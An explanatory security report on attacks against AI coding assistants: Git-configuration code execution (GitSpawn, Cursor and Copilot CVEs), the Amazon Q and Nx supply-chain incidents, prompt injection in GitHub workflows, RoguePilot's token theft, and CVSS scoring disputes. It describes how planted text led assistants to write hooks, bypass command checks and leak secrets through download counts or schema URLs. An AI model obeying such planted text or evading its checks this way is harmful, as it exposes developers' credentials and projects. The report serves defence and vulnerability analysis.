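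In a press report reposted on longform.social, Novee's Levkovich says that the Git behaviour is well documented and that what is new is Cursor deciding by itself to run Git operations. A person reading an unfamiliar project would rarely have reason to enter an obscure subfolder and run Git there. According to the same report, a checkout (switching to another version of the files) triggered the pre-commit hook. Git normally runs that hook before a commit, not at a checkout, so the press accounts probably left out a step.

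The official record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, describes a different attack under the same number. In this attack, a prompt injection gets the assistant to write to the `.git` folder, including its hooks, and Git runs the planted hook outside the sandbox the next time something triggers it. This resembles the Copilot flaw of 2025, in which the assistant could edit files that controlled what ran. Cursor fixed CVE-2026-26268 in version 2.5, and the record appeared on 13 February 2026. GitHub scored its severity at 8.1 and the National Vulnerability Database at 9.9. The record doesn't describe what version 2.5 changed. Preventing the assistant from writing to the `.git` folder would stop the attack in the record, but it might not stop a hook that was already in the project when the developer cloned it.

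GitHub Copilot's command-line version had a closely related flaw, CVE-2026-45033. In this case, the nested bare repository contained a helper setting instead of a hook, and the setting's command ran when the assistant performed Git operations. Rapid7 lists versions before 1.0.43 as affected.

News coverage sometimes confuses GitSpawn with another flaw in Claude Code that also involved the helper setting. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607* describes how an attacker could exploit Claude Code's handling of worktrees to overwrite files in the developer's home folder. The attack worked reliably only if the developer cloned a repository containing a prompt injection and ran Claude Code on it. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 2.1.163, but the fix does not affect GitSpawn.

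### Why a model that resists every injection would not have stopped GitSpawn

In GitSpawn, the harness ran the status check while assembling the first prompt, so the attacker's program had started before the model received anything. GitSpawn contained no text for a model to obey or refuse, so an assistant that resisted the injection in every test would have been as exposed as one that obeyed every planted instruction. Manifold, quoted by Heaton, says the vulnerability "is not in the model, or in anything new".

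The permission checks didn't help either, because they apply to commands that the model requests, and the harness ran this background check itself. Even if the harness had asked first, hardly any developer would have refused to let it run a Git status command. A classifier would have had the same problem, since the dangerous part was in a configuration file and not in the command.

The model had a larger part in Novee's attack on Cursor, since the Git command came from the model. But even a more cautious model would have had little reason to avoid a routine Git operation that helped complete the developer's request.

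### Waiting for trust, or cleaning the configuration

Other developer tools had the same flaw years earlier. Steven's advisory listed VS Code, the JetBrains editors and several others that ran Git as soon as somebody opened a folder. VS Code had fixed this in version 1.63.1 in 2021 by not running Git until the developer trusted the folder.

Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Claude Code at first checked the repository's status before showing the trust dialog. In version 2.0.34, Anthropic postponed the check until the developer had accepted the dialog. Sonar then found another way to run code through a project's Git configuration, which Anthropic fixed in 2.0.71. On 26 June 2026, Manifold reported that the original helper setting could run code again, and Anthropic fixed this in 2.1.196. paddo read the release notes for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version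 and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog, so users could not learn from them that the flaw had returned.

Manifold recommends that assistants clean the Git configuration every time they run Git in the background. The harness can do this by adding an option to each Git command to blank the helper setting for that run. The option overrides the repository's configuration file, so Git never starts the attacker's program.

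grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* tested this on a harmless copy of the attack. grith sells a security product for coding assistants, but the test is simple and anyone can repeat it.

| How grith ran the status check | Did the planted program run? |
|---|---|
| Git with its ordinary settings | Yes |
| With Git's protection against nested bare repositories | Yes |
| With the helper setting blanked for that call | No |

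The protection in the middle row is `safe.bareRepository`, a setting Git has offered since 2022 but leaves off by default. It blocked the attack when grith moved the planted configuration into a nested bare repository, but it has no effect on GitSpawn, which uses an ordinary repository.

A repository's Git configuration overrides a developer's global settings, so blanking the helper globally doesn't solve the problem. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, includes an AI-generated recommendation to blank it globally, but developers who do so will still be vulnerable.

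Cleaning Git calls still protects developers after they trust a repository, whereas a harness that only waits for trust would run the helper once they agreed. But the vendor has to clean every call and cover every dangerous setting. Claude Code's cloud review command, `ultrareview`, was added in version 2.1.111, after Sonar's findings, and makes its own Git calls. On 15 July, Manifold reported that a different setting, which it has not named publicly, could run a program through that command before the developer was asked to trust the repository.

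A fixed list of settings to override may never be complete. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026), published on 2 October, describes a flaw in a desktop Git program for developers who work with AI assistants. The program's developers had already blocked four ways to run a command, and a comment in their code mentioned one they hadn't blocked, the clean filter. This is a command that transforms a file's contents before Git stores or compares them. The repository's author chooses the filter's name and assigns it to particular files, so the program can't disable every such filter by clearing one known setting. The attacker's program ran when a developer viewed the changes to such a file. The company behind the program fixed the flaw in Reasonix Studio 2.21.0, and GitLab says it has found the same class of flaw in several widely used coding agents that it hasn't yet named. GitLab advises vendors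 to override every relevant setting on every Git call, or to avoid the Git functions that use filters.

A harness could reasonably run no Git commands until the developer trusts the folder, and then clean the configuration as well. It would still need to make sure it calls the real Git, because no Git option would have stopped the PATH attack by Datadog Security Labs.

### Patch status

Vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates, so they already knew about most of the flaws. The table gives the latest published status, from September 2026, compiled by grith and paddo.

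| Product | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, start-up check | Closed as a duplicate of a report from the same day | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Still open in 2.1.252 on 1 September, no confirmed fix since |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Published three CVEs | Fixed in command-line version 0.131.0 and in the desktop app |
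| Cursor | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed, without an advisory |
| goose | Acknowledged | Fixed in 1.44.0 (CVE-2026-72718) |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Accepted | No fix as of 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Closed as a duplicate of a report marked "informative" | No fix as of 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | No reply after six attempts to make contact | No fix as of 0.21.0 (CVE-2026-71963) |

The second Claude Code entry, the cloud review flaw, is the hardest to judge. grith's and paddo's findings cover only the helper setting, and this flaw uses a different one, so they don't show whether Anthropic has fixed it. grith found that versions 2.1.263 and later blank the helper setting, and concluded that Anthropic added this protection at some point after 2.1.252. paddo found that the helper setting did nothing in version 2.1.259. On 28 September, Digital Matters advised developers to use at least version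 2.1.265 and still described the cloud review flaw as unresolved.

Blake lists Codex among the products that were still vulnerable when Manifold published, but OpenAI's records give fixed versions. CVE-2026-19592 covers the helper setting in both the command-line and desktop versions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) describes a flaw in the desktop app, which followed a repository's setting for where to find hooks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers another desktop flaw, which ran a filter as soon as the user opened the folder. All three are fixed on desktop in build 26.519.22136 for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows.

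Manifold and contestants at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, both found such flaws in Codex. The contestants found the two that affect only the desktop app, and OpenAI received both reports on 2 June, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) and its companion advisory. According to OpenCVE's entries, none of the three is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

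Users of Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes Agent have to protect themselves until a fixed version appears. Manifold advises anyone who receives a repository as files to open `.git/config` in a text editor before starting an assistant in it, and to look for any setting that names a program. Developers who can get the project's address can clone it instead, which does not copy the sender's configuration.

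## How severe code execution on a developer's machine is

Researchers usually end a demonstration of such an attack by opening the calculator. A real attacker would run something else with the same rights, and a developer's account gives access to far more than one project. Vendors and vulnerability databases rate the severity of these flaws with CVSS scores, but they give similar attacks quite different scores. Two incidents from the summer of 2025, in Amazon's Q Developer extension and the Nx packages, show the possible harm more concretely.

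### What one command can reach

A command that runs under the developer's account can usually reach everything listed below without an administrator password. Several examples come from malware that attackers spread in August 2025 through Nx, a JavaScript build tool.

- Source code. The command can read every project in the developer's folders, including private ones that have nothing to do with the malicious repository.
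- Credentials for code hosting. Access tokens and SSH keys let their holder download and change repositories without a password. The Hacker News (2025) reported that GitHub tokens made up the vast majority of the 2,349 distinct secrets in the Nx leak.
- Keys for cloud accounts, databases and AI services. Developers often keep these in plain text files inside a project. The Nx leak included keys for Amazon Web Services, PostgreSQL, OpenAI and Anthropic.
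- Signing keys and publishing tokens. A signing key marks a release as genuine, and a publishing token lets its holder upload new versions of a package. An attacker who has them can send malicious updates to people who never saw the repository. Malware can't copy a key from a hardware device, though it may be able to use the key while the device is connected.
- Browser sessions and wallets. According to Semgrep's *Security Alert*, the Nx malware searched for private keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the storage where browsers keep data for websites. With a stolen session, an attacker may be able to use a site as the developer without logging in.
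- Start-up files. The shell runs these whenever the developer opens a terminal, so one added line can restart the attacker's program long after the developer has deleted the repository.
- Other projects. An attack can reach colleagues through the developer's other repositories, as Rehberger and Persistent Security warned about Copilot. Attacks can also spread through package registries. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 compromised packages across three incidents that year, one of which was Nx.

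### How the Copilot flaw came to score 7.8

CVE-2025-53773, the flaw that let Copilot switch off its own approval prompts, has a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.8. Microsoft chose a value for each of eight metrics, which appear in MITRE's record as a string of abbreviations called a vector. The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, assigns a number to most of these values.

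| Metric | Microsoft's choice | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Required | 0.62 |
| Scope (whether the attack crosses a security boundary) | Unchanged | Determines which formula applies |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for all three | 0.56 each |

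NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formulas that combine them:

1. The combined loss is 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915.
2. The impact is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87.
3. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83.
4. The unrounded impact and exploitability add up to 7.71. CVSS scores always round up to the next tenth, which gives 7.8.

The three losses are already at their maximum, so only the other metrics could raise the score. Changing "Local" to "Network" would give 8.8.

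Microsoft's vector also includes temporal metrics, which describe circumstances that change over time. They would lower the score to 6.8 because an official fix exists and Microsoft rated exploit code for the flaw as "unproven". That rating is hard to justify, since Rehberger had demonstrated the attack and Microsoft had reproduced it.

### Why a remote attack counts as local

In CVSS, the attack vector describes how the attack enters the vulnerable program, not where the attacker is, so an attack by someone who never touches the machine can still be rated "Local". FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) reserves "Network" for flaws in a program's handling of network traffic. It recommends "Local" when the user has to download or receive malicious content, such as a malicious document, whether the content arrives through a web link or on a USB stick. A repository with planted text fits this description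 well, because the text would have the same effect on Copilot if it came from a USB stick.

The security company Flashpoint objected to this convention because Microsoft's combination of choices could describe either an attack by someone already on the machine or one by a stranger who tricks a user into opening a file. Flashpoint also pointed out that a standard local privilege escalation scores 8.4, higher than code execution through a malicious PDF, even though attackers have long favoured malicious PDFs. Tripwire, another security company, found that FIRST's guidance for version 3.0 contradicted itself, because the user guide recommended "Local" for such files but a worked example used "Network".

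### What the score leaves out

FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". The base score is the same for a student's laptop as for one used to sign a company's releases. An organization can adjust the score for its own circumstances, but rating its data as especially important would not raise the Copilot flaw's score, because the formula caps the combined loss at 0.915 and the flaw already reaches that cap.

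Analysts also count only the harm they are confident an attacker can cause. In FIRST's example, a web server reveals an administrator's password. The analyst counts the loss of confidentiality but not what the attacker might do after logging in, because nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a login page. Similarly, the Copilot score doesn't cover what an attacker might later do with a stolen cloud key or the harm to colleagues who receive malicious code from the developer's account.

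The score also depends very little on how often an attack works. Attack complexity has only two values, so an assistant that follows planted instructions 80% of the time could get the same score as one that follows them 1% of the time.

### Three scores for one Cursor flaw

CVE-2026-26268 is the Cursor flaw in which planted text could lead the assistant to write a Git hook that later ran outside the sandbox. GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.0, in addition to GitHub's 8.1 and the 9.9 from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The NVD shows the 8.0 for GitHub's vector. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, chose the vector behind the 9.9.

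| | Copilot flaw (Microsoft) | Cursor flaw (GitHub) | Cursor flaw (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | Network | Network |
| Complexity | Low | High | Low |
| Privileges needed | None | High | Low |
| User interaction | Required | None | None |
| Scope | Unchanged | Changed | Changed |
| Score | 7.8 | 8.1 or 8.0 | 9.9 |

GitHub's software probably produced 8.1 rather than 8.0 because it used the CVSS 3.1 formula for scores adjusted to an organization's circumstances. That formula differs slightly from the base formula and gives 8.03 for GitHub's vector even without adjustments, which rounds up to 8.1. The base formula gives 7.94, which rounds up to 8.0.

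NIST's score is higher because of how it rated complexity and privileges, though the record includes no reasons for those ratings. GitHub may have chosen high complexity because planted text doesn't always work, while NIST may have reasoned that an attacker can refine the text beforehand. GitHub's rating of high required privileges is harder to explain, since planting text in a project often requires none. Perhaps GitHub treated the hijacked assistant as the attacker, because the assistant already has broad rights in the project.

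GitHub and NIST also agreed on attack vector, user interaction and scope, where Microsoft had chosen differently. The scope differs because only the Cursor attack escapes a sandbox, which FIRST counts as a change of scope. The other two differences are more surprising, since both attacks begin with planted text. With Microsoft's first four choices and the changed scope, the Cursor flaw would score 8.6. By this measure, the sandbox escape accounts for 0.8 of the 2.1 points between the Copilot flaw's score and NIST's score for Cursor. The remaining 1.3 points come from scorers treating similar circumstances differently.

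Such disagreements aren't limited to coding assistants. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Autodesk as of 02/07/2026* (2026) includes a flaw that NIST and the software company Autodesk scored differently on four of eight metrics. Autodesk rated the attack vector "Local" and NIST rated it "Network", and they also disagreed about the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The choice of score can affect how quickly organizations install a fix. Scores of 9.0 and above count as "critical", and Flashpoint notes that many organizations install only critical fixes outside their regular schedule. A company that relied on NIST's score would therefore hurry to update Cursor, while one that used GitHub's might wait.

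A high severity score also doesn't mean that attackers are likely to use the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In June 2026, the estimate shown with MITRE's record of the Copilot flaw was 12%. The Cursor flaw has higher severity scores, but GCVE shows an estimate of 0.7% for it in October.

### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

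In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious code into Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code. The code was meant to start Amazon's command-line assistant and instruct it to wipe data. It shipped in version 1.84.0 of the extension, so developers didn't have to open a hostile repository to be exposed.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration had more permissions than it should have. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in the new version.

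The code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error made its call to the assistant fail. Amazon examined the code and concluded that it had changed nothing in any service or customer's environment. The company didn't publish the number of installations, so it is unclear how many people received the code.

Amazon replaced the token, withdrew 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0 without the malicious code. It told customers to remove every copy of the old version, including any that other developers had adapted. Its first bulletin described only an attempted modification and said it had not affected end users (reposted in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code*, 2025). Two days later, Amazon revised the bulletin to acknowledge that it had distributed the malicious code. A customer who read only the first bulletin might not have known that the code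 was on their machine.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-8217* gives the flaw a score of 4.0, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) adds a score of 5.1 under the newer CVSS 4.0. The score of 4.0 reflects the code as Amazon shipped it, with a low loss of integrity and no other loss. A successful wipe would cause a high loss of both integrity and availability, raising the 4.0 score to 7.7. Even if the code had been correct, the model might still have refused the instruction. But the attacker's mistake stopped the attack before any of the assistant's safeguards could affect it.

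### The Nx packages, August 2025

On 26 August 2025, attackers exploited one of the Nx project's automated GitHub workflows to steal its npm publishing token, then used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx packages. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the incident, Strumpflohner says people install Nx about six million times a week.

The malware worked as follows:

1. npm ran the attacker's script as soon as it had installed the package. According to The Hacker News, this often happened through the Nx extension for VS Code, so some victims may not have installed the package by hand.
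2. The script looked for assistants such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI on the machine and started them with their approval prompts turned off.
3. It asked the assistant to find files that might contain secrets and to save a list of their locations.
4. It uploaded the stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, using the GitHub command-line tool on the victim's machine.

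The malware also added a line to the shell's start-up files that tried to shut down the computer when the developer opened a terminal. The malware ran only on Linux and macOS.

The attackers' script was already running under the developer's account before it started the assistant, and it could have searched the same files itself. According to Semgrep, using the assistant made the attack harder to detect, because the attackers could use a prompt in place of search code that security scanners might recognise. Approval prompts offered no protection, because the malware controlled how the assistant was started.

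Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the assistants followed the malware's instructions in hundreds of cases, though AI providers' safeguards sometimes stopped them. breached.company, citing Wiz, says half the victims had at least one command-line assistant installed. The security company StepSecurity calls the attack the first known case of malware using developers' AI assistants. The attacker behind the Amazon Q code had apparently tried something similar a month earlier.

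Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, a copy of the maintainers' advisory, doesn't give a number of victims. It lists eight malicious versions of the main package. The first was published at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time, and npm had removed all eight by 10:44 p.m. This matches Strumpflohner's statement that the malicious packages were available for four hours. But according to the advisory, two other packages published at the start of the attack were not removed until 6:20 the next morning, so they may have been available for nearly twelve hours.

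The security company GitGuardian found 1,346 repositories with the name the malware used, according to The Hacker News. Wiz counted about 1,700 affected users and 20,000 stolen files, according to breached.company. The number of weekly installations is therefore a poor estimate of the number of victims.

The theft led to further damage after npm had removed the packages. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories containing them. In a second wave, attackers used at least 480 compromised accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organizations, to make over 6,700 private repositories public. One organization had more than 700 repositories exposed. Wiz found thousands of valid credentials in the newly public code. By the evening of 30 August, GitHub had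 revoked most of the originally leaked tokens, and about 5% still worked.

Updating Nx was therefore not enough for anyone who had installed a malicious version. The advisory told victims to replace their credentials and check their start-up files. They also had to revoke the GitHub command-line tool's access to their account, since the old token could otherwise remain valid. The maintainers stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now require manual approval for each release. Strumpflohner recommends keeping fewer secrets in plain text on development machines, which would also reduce the harm from the attacks on coding assistants.

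Fluid Attacks' copy of the advisory rates the incident "critical", but its CVSS 3.1 vector gives a base score of 7.5, which is only "high". The Copilot flaw has a higher score, although it has no documented victims.

### Real attacks and demonstrations

Up to late 2026, the documented attacks on developers' own machines mostly relied on ordinary malware or on settings that run commands. Nx is the clearest case of large-scale harm. Attackers in the Contagious Interview campaign used VS Code tasks, and malicious npm packages installed hooks in Claude Code. None of these attacks required a model to obey text planted in a repository. The Amazon Q attack was also real, but Amazon found no damage.

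The attacks on Copilot and Cursor through planted text, 0DIN's set-up instructions and GitSpawn are known from researchers' demonstrations. CISA's assessments list no exploitation of CVE-2025-53773 or CVE-2026-26268, but this is weak evidence that nobody has used them, because CISA assessed the Copilot flaw within a day of the CVE's publication and the Cursor flaw within about four hours. Neither record includes a later assessment.

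Successful attacks could also go unnoticed. An assistant's commands may look like the developer's own in the system's logs, and the attacker can remove the planted text from the repository afterwards. Researchers could count victims of the Nx attack because the malware published their data in public repositories with a recognisable name. If the attacker had sent the data to a private server, researchers would have had much less to find.

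## Coding assistants on build servers

The attackers in both the Nx and Amazon Q incidents began with a token from a project's automated build system. These systems run on build servers, which test, package and publish code when the repository changes. Coding assistants now work on these servers too, where they read text from strangers and no developer is present to approve their commands.

### Why projects run assistants unattended

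On GitHub, a file in the repository defines a workflow, and an event such as a new pull request starts it on a temporary machine called a runner. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on prompt injection in these workflows, notes that most major AI vendors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now supply a ready-made workflow.

In TechTarget's *Google adds Gemini CLI for GitHub Actions coding agent*, Ryan Salva of Google explains that the company developed the GitHub Actions version because users were sending the Gemini CLI project so many ideas and contributions that his team wanted to automate issue sorting and code review. Its ready-made workflows label and prioritise new issues, review pull requests, and take on a task when somebody mentions the assistant in a comment.

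An assistant that sorts bug reports has to read them, and on a public project anyone with a GitHub account can write one. Opening an issue delivers the attacker's planted text and can also start the assistant, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade a developer to clone or trust anything. Nobody is at the build server to answer an approval prompt, so the project has to decide in advance which commands may run.

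Vendors restrict who can start an assistant. Claude Code's and Codex's workflows require write permission by default, CyberScoop reports, but the security company Aikido found settings that override this. Projects that want an assistant to help with strangers' issues have a reason to use those settings. The restriction can also fail. GMO Flatt Security found that Claude Code's action checked for a human account when somebody mentioned Claude in a comment, but not when the workflow file supplied the prompt. According to *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026), this flaw had a severity score of 7.8 and let an attacker steal secrets and push malicious code to any repository that ran the vulnerable workflow.

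### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee, the company that also demonstrated the Git hook attack on Cursor, tested the repositories where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their assistants. He used default or recommended configurations, so a customer's mistake could not explain the results. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) describes an attack that anyone could start by opening an issue, even from an account with no rights in the repository. Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

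| Assistant | What the test reached | Severity | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Code execution on the runner and theft of its secrets | 6.5 or 9.1 for the last of three methods | A series of patches, with the last method fixed in 2.1.163 |
| Gemini CLI | Code execution on the runner and theft of its secrets | 10.0 | Version 0.39.1 and a new trust model for unattended runs |
| Codex | Control of the next agent run | None reported | Separate, isolated jobs in OpenAI's own workflow |

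Anthropic's workflow allowed some Git commands in advance and put them through 23 checks for hidden commands. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes how Meged got past them. The checks treated the value of one Git option as harmless text, but Git treated it as the location of a program and ran that program.

Anthropic then removed the assistant's access to the shell for such commands. Meged's second method used commands that Claude Code approves automatically because they are read-only. He explains in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that approving a read-only command and publishing its output can each be reasonable, but doing both can publish a secret.

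After another patch, he turned to Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the tool could open any page on Hugging Face without asking for permission. Anyone can publish AI models on Hugging Face, and the site counts requests for certain files as downloads. Planted text could therefore make Claude Code encode a secret in the download counts of the attacker's pages, without contacting a server the attacker controlled. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163.

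GitLab gives this flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 6.5, while Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking service, lists it at 9.1 under the same version. The lower score is for an attack that needs a user to take part and can't alter data, while the higher score is for one that needs no user and causes a high loss of integrity. No user takes part in an unattended workflow, so the higher score is more realistic on that point, but a flaw that only leaks data shouldn't also count as a high loss of integrity. Changing only the user-interaction metric in GitLab's score would give 7.5. The CVE describes only the Hugging Face method, so none of these scores reflects the code execution that Meged achieved first.

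Meged doesn't think Anthropic's fixes were careless. Each one blocked the bypass he had reported and also showed him where to look next. He complains that paying a bounty for each bypass makes the problem look solved, when the same weak point between two parts of the program remains.

### Secrets left within reach

Google relied on a list of permitted commands and on removing secrets from the environment of the process that ran them. When the product launched in 2025, Salva presented the list as a way to explicitly approve every shell command. Meged found that Gemini CLI didn't enforce the configured restriction when a command ran. The process that had started the command still held the credentials, and the attack read them from there, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

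Antunovic's *The Gemini CLI CVSS 10 Attack* reports that Google released the patch on 24 April 2026. It adds that researchers at Pillar Security had used one public issue to push code to the main branch of the Gemini CLI repository, which more than 101,000 GitHub users had starred. In that project, at least, a stranger's text could change software that other people install.

Claude Code's GitHub action had the same kind of flaw. It could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its separate tool for reading files could still retrieve them from the running process (Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic blocked this in Claude Code version 2.1.128. Microsoft's researchers had started looking after they saw prompt injection attempts against such workflows in public repositories.

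GitHub's Copilot agent had a similar gap. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University got past three protections in the agent: a filter on secrets in the environment, a scanner for leaked secrets and a network firewall. The secrets were still in the parent process, encoding hid them from the scanner, and an ordinary Git push sent them out through a channel the firewall allowed. GitHub called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation".

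A secret hidden from one tool is still on the machine, and an assistant usually has other tools that might be able to read it. It is safer not to give the job the secret at all.

### Codex and the shared folder

OpenAI's workflow searched for duplicate issues in two passes that shared a working folder. The first pass read an issue filed by a stranger, and the second had more privileges. In Meged's attack, the first pass wrote instructions into AGENTS.md, the rule file that Codex loads when it starts, and the second pass loaded them as if the project's maintainers had written them. Checking the first pass's answer wouldn't have helped, because the answer could be correct even though the attack was in AGENTS.md.

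Codex runs in a sandbox by default, but Help Net Security explains that the sandbox protects only a specific list of paths. The workflow needed to keep the first pass from influencing the second, but the sandbox couldn't do this because it let the first pass write a rule file.

Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Witts says all of Meged's findings have patches. But a project that uses a similar workflow has its own workflow file, which OpenAI's edits don't change, so updating the assistant may leave the fault in place.

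Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it attacked, according to SC Media. The count, which excludes private repositories, measures possible exposure, not successful attacks, since some of those projects may use narrower tokens or restrict who can start the assistant. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* reports that Aikido had earlier found the general pattern at five or more Fortune 500 companies.

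### RoguePilot

GitHub Codespaces is somewhere between a laptop and a build server. It gives a developer a temporary workspace in the cloud, with VS Code and Copilot already installed. The developer can open one directly from an issue. At the time of the attack, Copilot received the issue's description as a prompt when the workspace was opened this way, before the developer had typed anything.

In February 2026, Orca Security showed how an attacker could use this to steal a repository token, in an attack it named RoguePilot. The instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't show on the rendered page.

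1. The planted text told Copilot to check out a pull request that the attacker had prepared. It contained a link that looked like a project file but led to the file where Codespaces stores the token.
2. Copilot's file tools could only work inside the project folder, but the check didn't follow links, so Copilot read the token.
3. Copilot created a data file that named a web address for its schema, a description of the file's format. The address included the token.
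4. VS Code downloads such schemas automatically, so it sent the token to the attacker's server.

SecurityWeek reports that the attack needed no approval and that GitHub has patched the flaw. Orca calls the result a full repository takeover because the token usually allows both reading and writing.

Orca's researcher had already used the last step against Cursor in joint work with Marzouk, and Cursor responded by turning off automatic schema downloads by default. They were still on in Codespaces. The developer was present throughout, but opening the workspace was enough to start the assistant, and nothing after that required a decision. This complicates the view that human oversight is the main difference between a laptop and a build server.

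### A build server compared with a laptop

A runner is normally deleted after one job, along with any back door in its start-up files. A permanent build server lacks this protection. A runner also holds none of the personal data or unrelated projects found on a developer's laptop, and its automatic token usually covers a single repository, whereas a developer's own credentials may cover dozens.

But the damage can last much longer than the machine. GitHub's automatic token expires soon after the job ends, but an attacker can quickly use it to push a commit, which remains in the repository. Keys for AI services and package registries can remain valid until somebody replaces them. SecurityBrief quotes Anthropic's assessment that the exposure could include "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets". In its assessment, Google mentioned supply chain compromises, in which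 an attacker reaches a project's users by changing the software they install.

One attack of this kind apparently led to a tampered public release. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, citing The Hacker News, reports that in February 2026 attackers compromised a Claude Code workflow belonging to Cline, another coding assistant. They stole a publishing token and used it to release Cline 2.3.0, containing an unauthorised agent. That version was online for about eight hours.

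A maintainer's laptop may hold the same publishing token as the build server, so for a popular package a compromise of either machine can be equally dangerous. The build server is easier to reach, though, because a workflow may read a new issue within minutes, while an attacker who targets the laptop has to wait for the maintainer to open the right project.

### A workflow with less to steal

Projects can limit the damage by giving the assistant that reads strangers' text no means of changing the project. A workflow that labels new issues could work like this:

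1. A reading job starts on a fresh runner with a read-only repository token. The assistant reads the issue and proposes a label.
2. An ordinary program checks that the proposal is one of the project's existing labels and discards everything else the assistant produced.
3. A writing job starts on another fresh runner and applies the label. Its token can edit issues but not code. It runs no assistant and receives neither the issue's text nor any file from the first job.

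If an attacker uses planted text to take over the assistant in this design, they can mislabel an issue. On a public project, the read-only token gives access to code that anyone can already read. On a private project, it could expose the source code, so the project would also need to control where the assistant can send data.

The third step works only if nothing except the label carries over, and OpenAI's shared folder did not ensure this. Saved caches and downloaded build files can connect separate runs in the same way. Underhill advises teams to treat files that a workflow generates as untrusted until they are validated. Meged recommends tracing everything the assistant can influence to whatever uses it next, particularly if that later stage has more privileges.

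The key for calling the model is a difficult secret to remove because the assistant normally needs it. Making the repository token read-only does not protect this key. In Guan's attack on Gemini CLI, the assistant posted the key in a public comment. Google offers some customers short-lived credentials instead of a permanent key, which makes them less useful to a thief. A project can also keep the assistant's raw output out of public comments and logs. According to Techzine, GitHub plans to add more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections to Actions.

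This design works less well when the assistant writes code, because a program can't check a bug fix as easily as a label. The assistant can still output its changes as a patch, and a separate job can turn the patch into a pull request for a person to review. The project should run the patch's tests without access to secrets, since the tests could contain code that the attacker got the assistant to write. The reviewer also needs to look for changes to rule and workflow files, since these could give the attacker control of the next run.

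## Who approves the command: the developer or a classifier

On a developer's own machine, unlike on a build server, an assistant can ask the developer for approval before it runs a command. Usage data from Claude Code show that developers nearly always approve. Anthropic and OpenAI also let a second model decide in the developer's place.

### How developers answer approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, Anthropic reported in August 2026. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, noting that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests.

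The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Most commands are harmless, so a developer who read each one closely would also approve nearly all of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of requests. Developers also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach. An overall approval rate doesn't show how people respond to the rare dangerous command, which is the important question.

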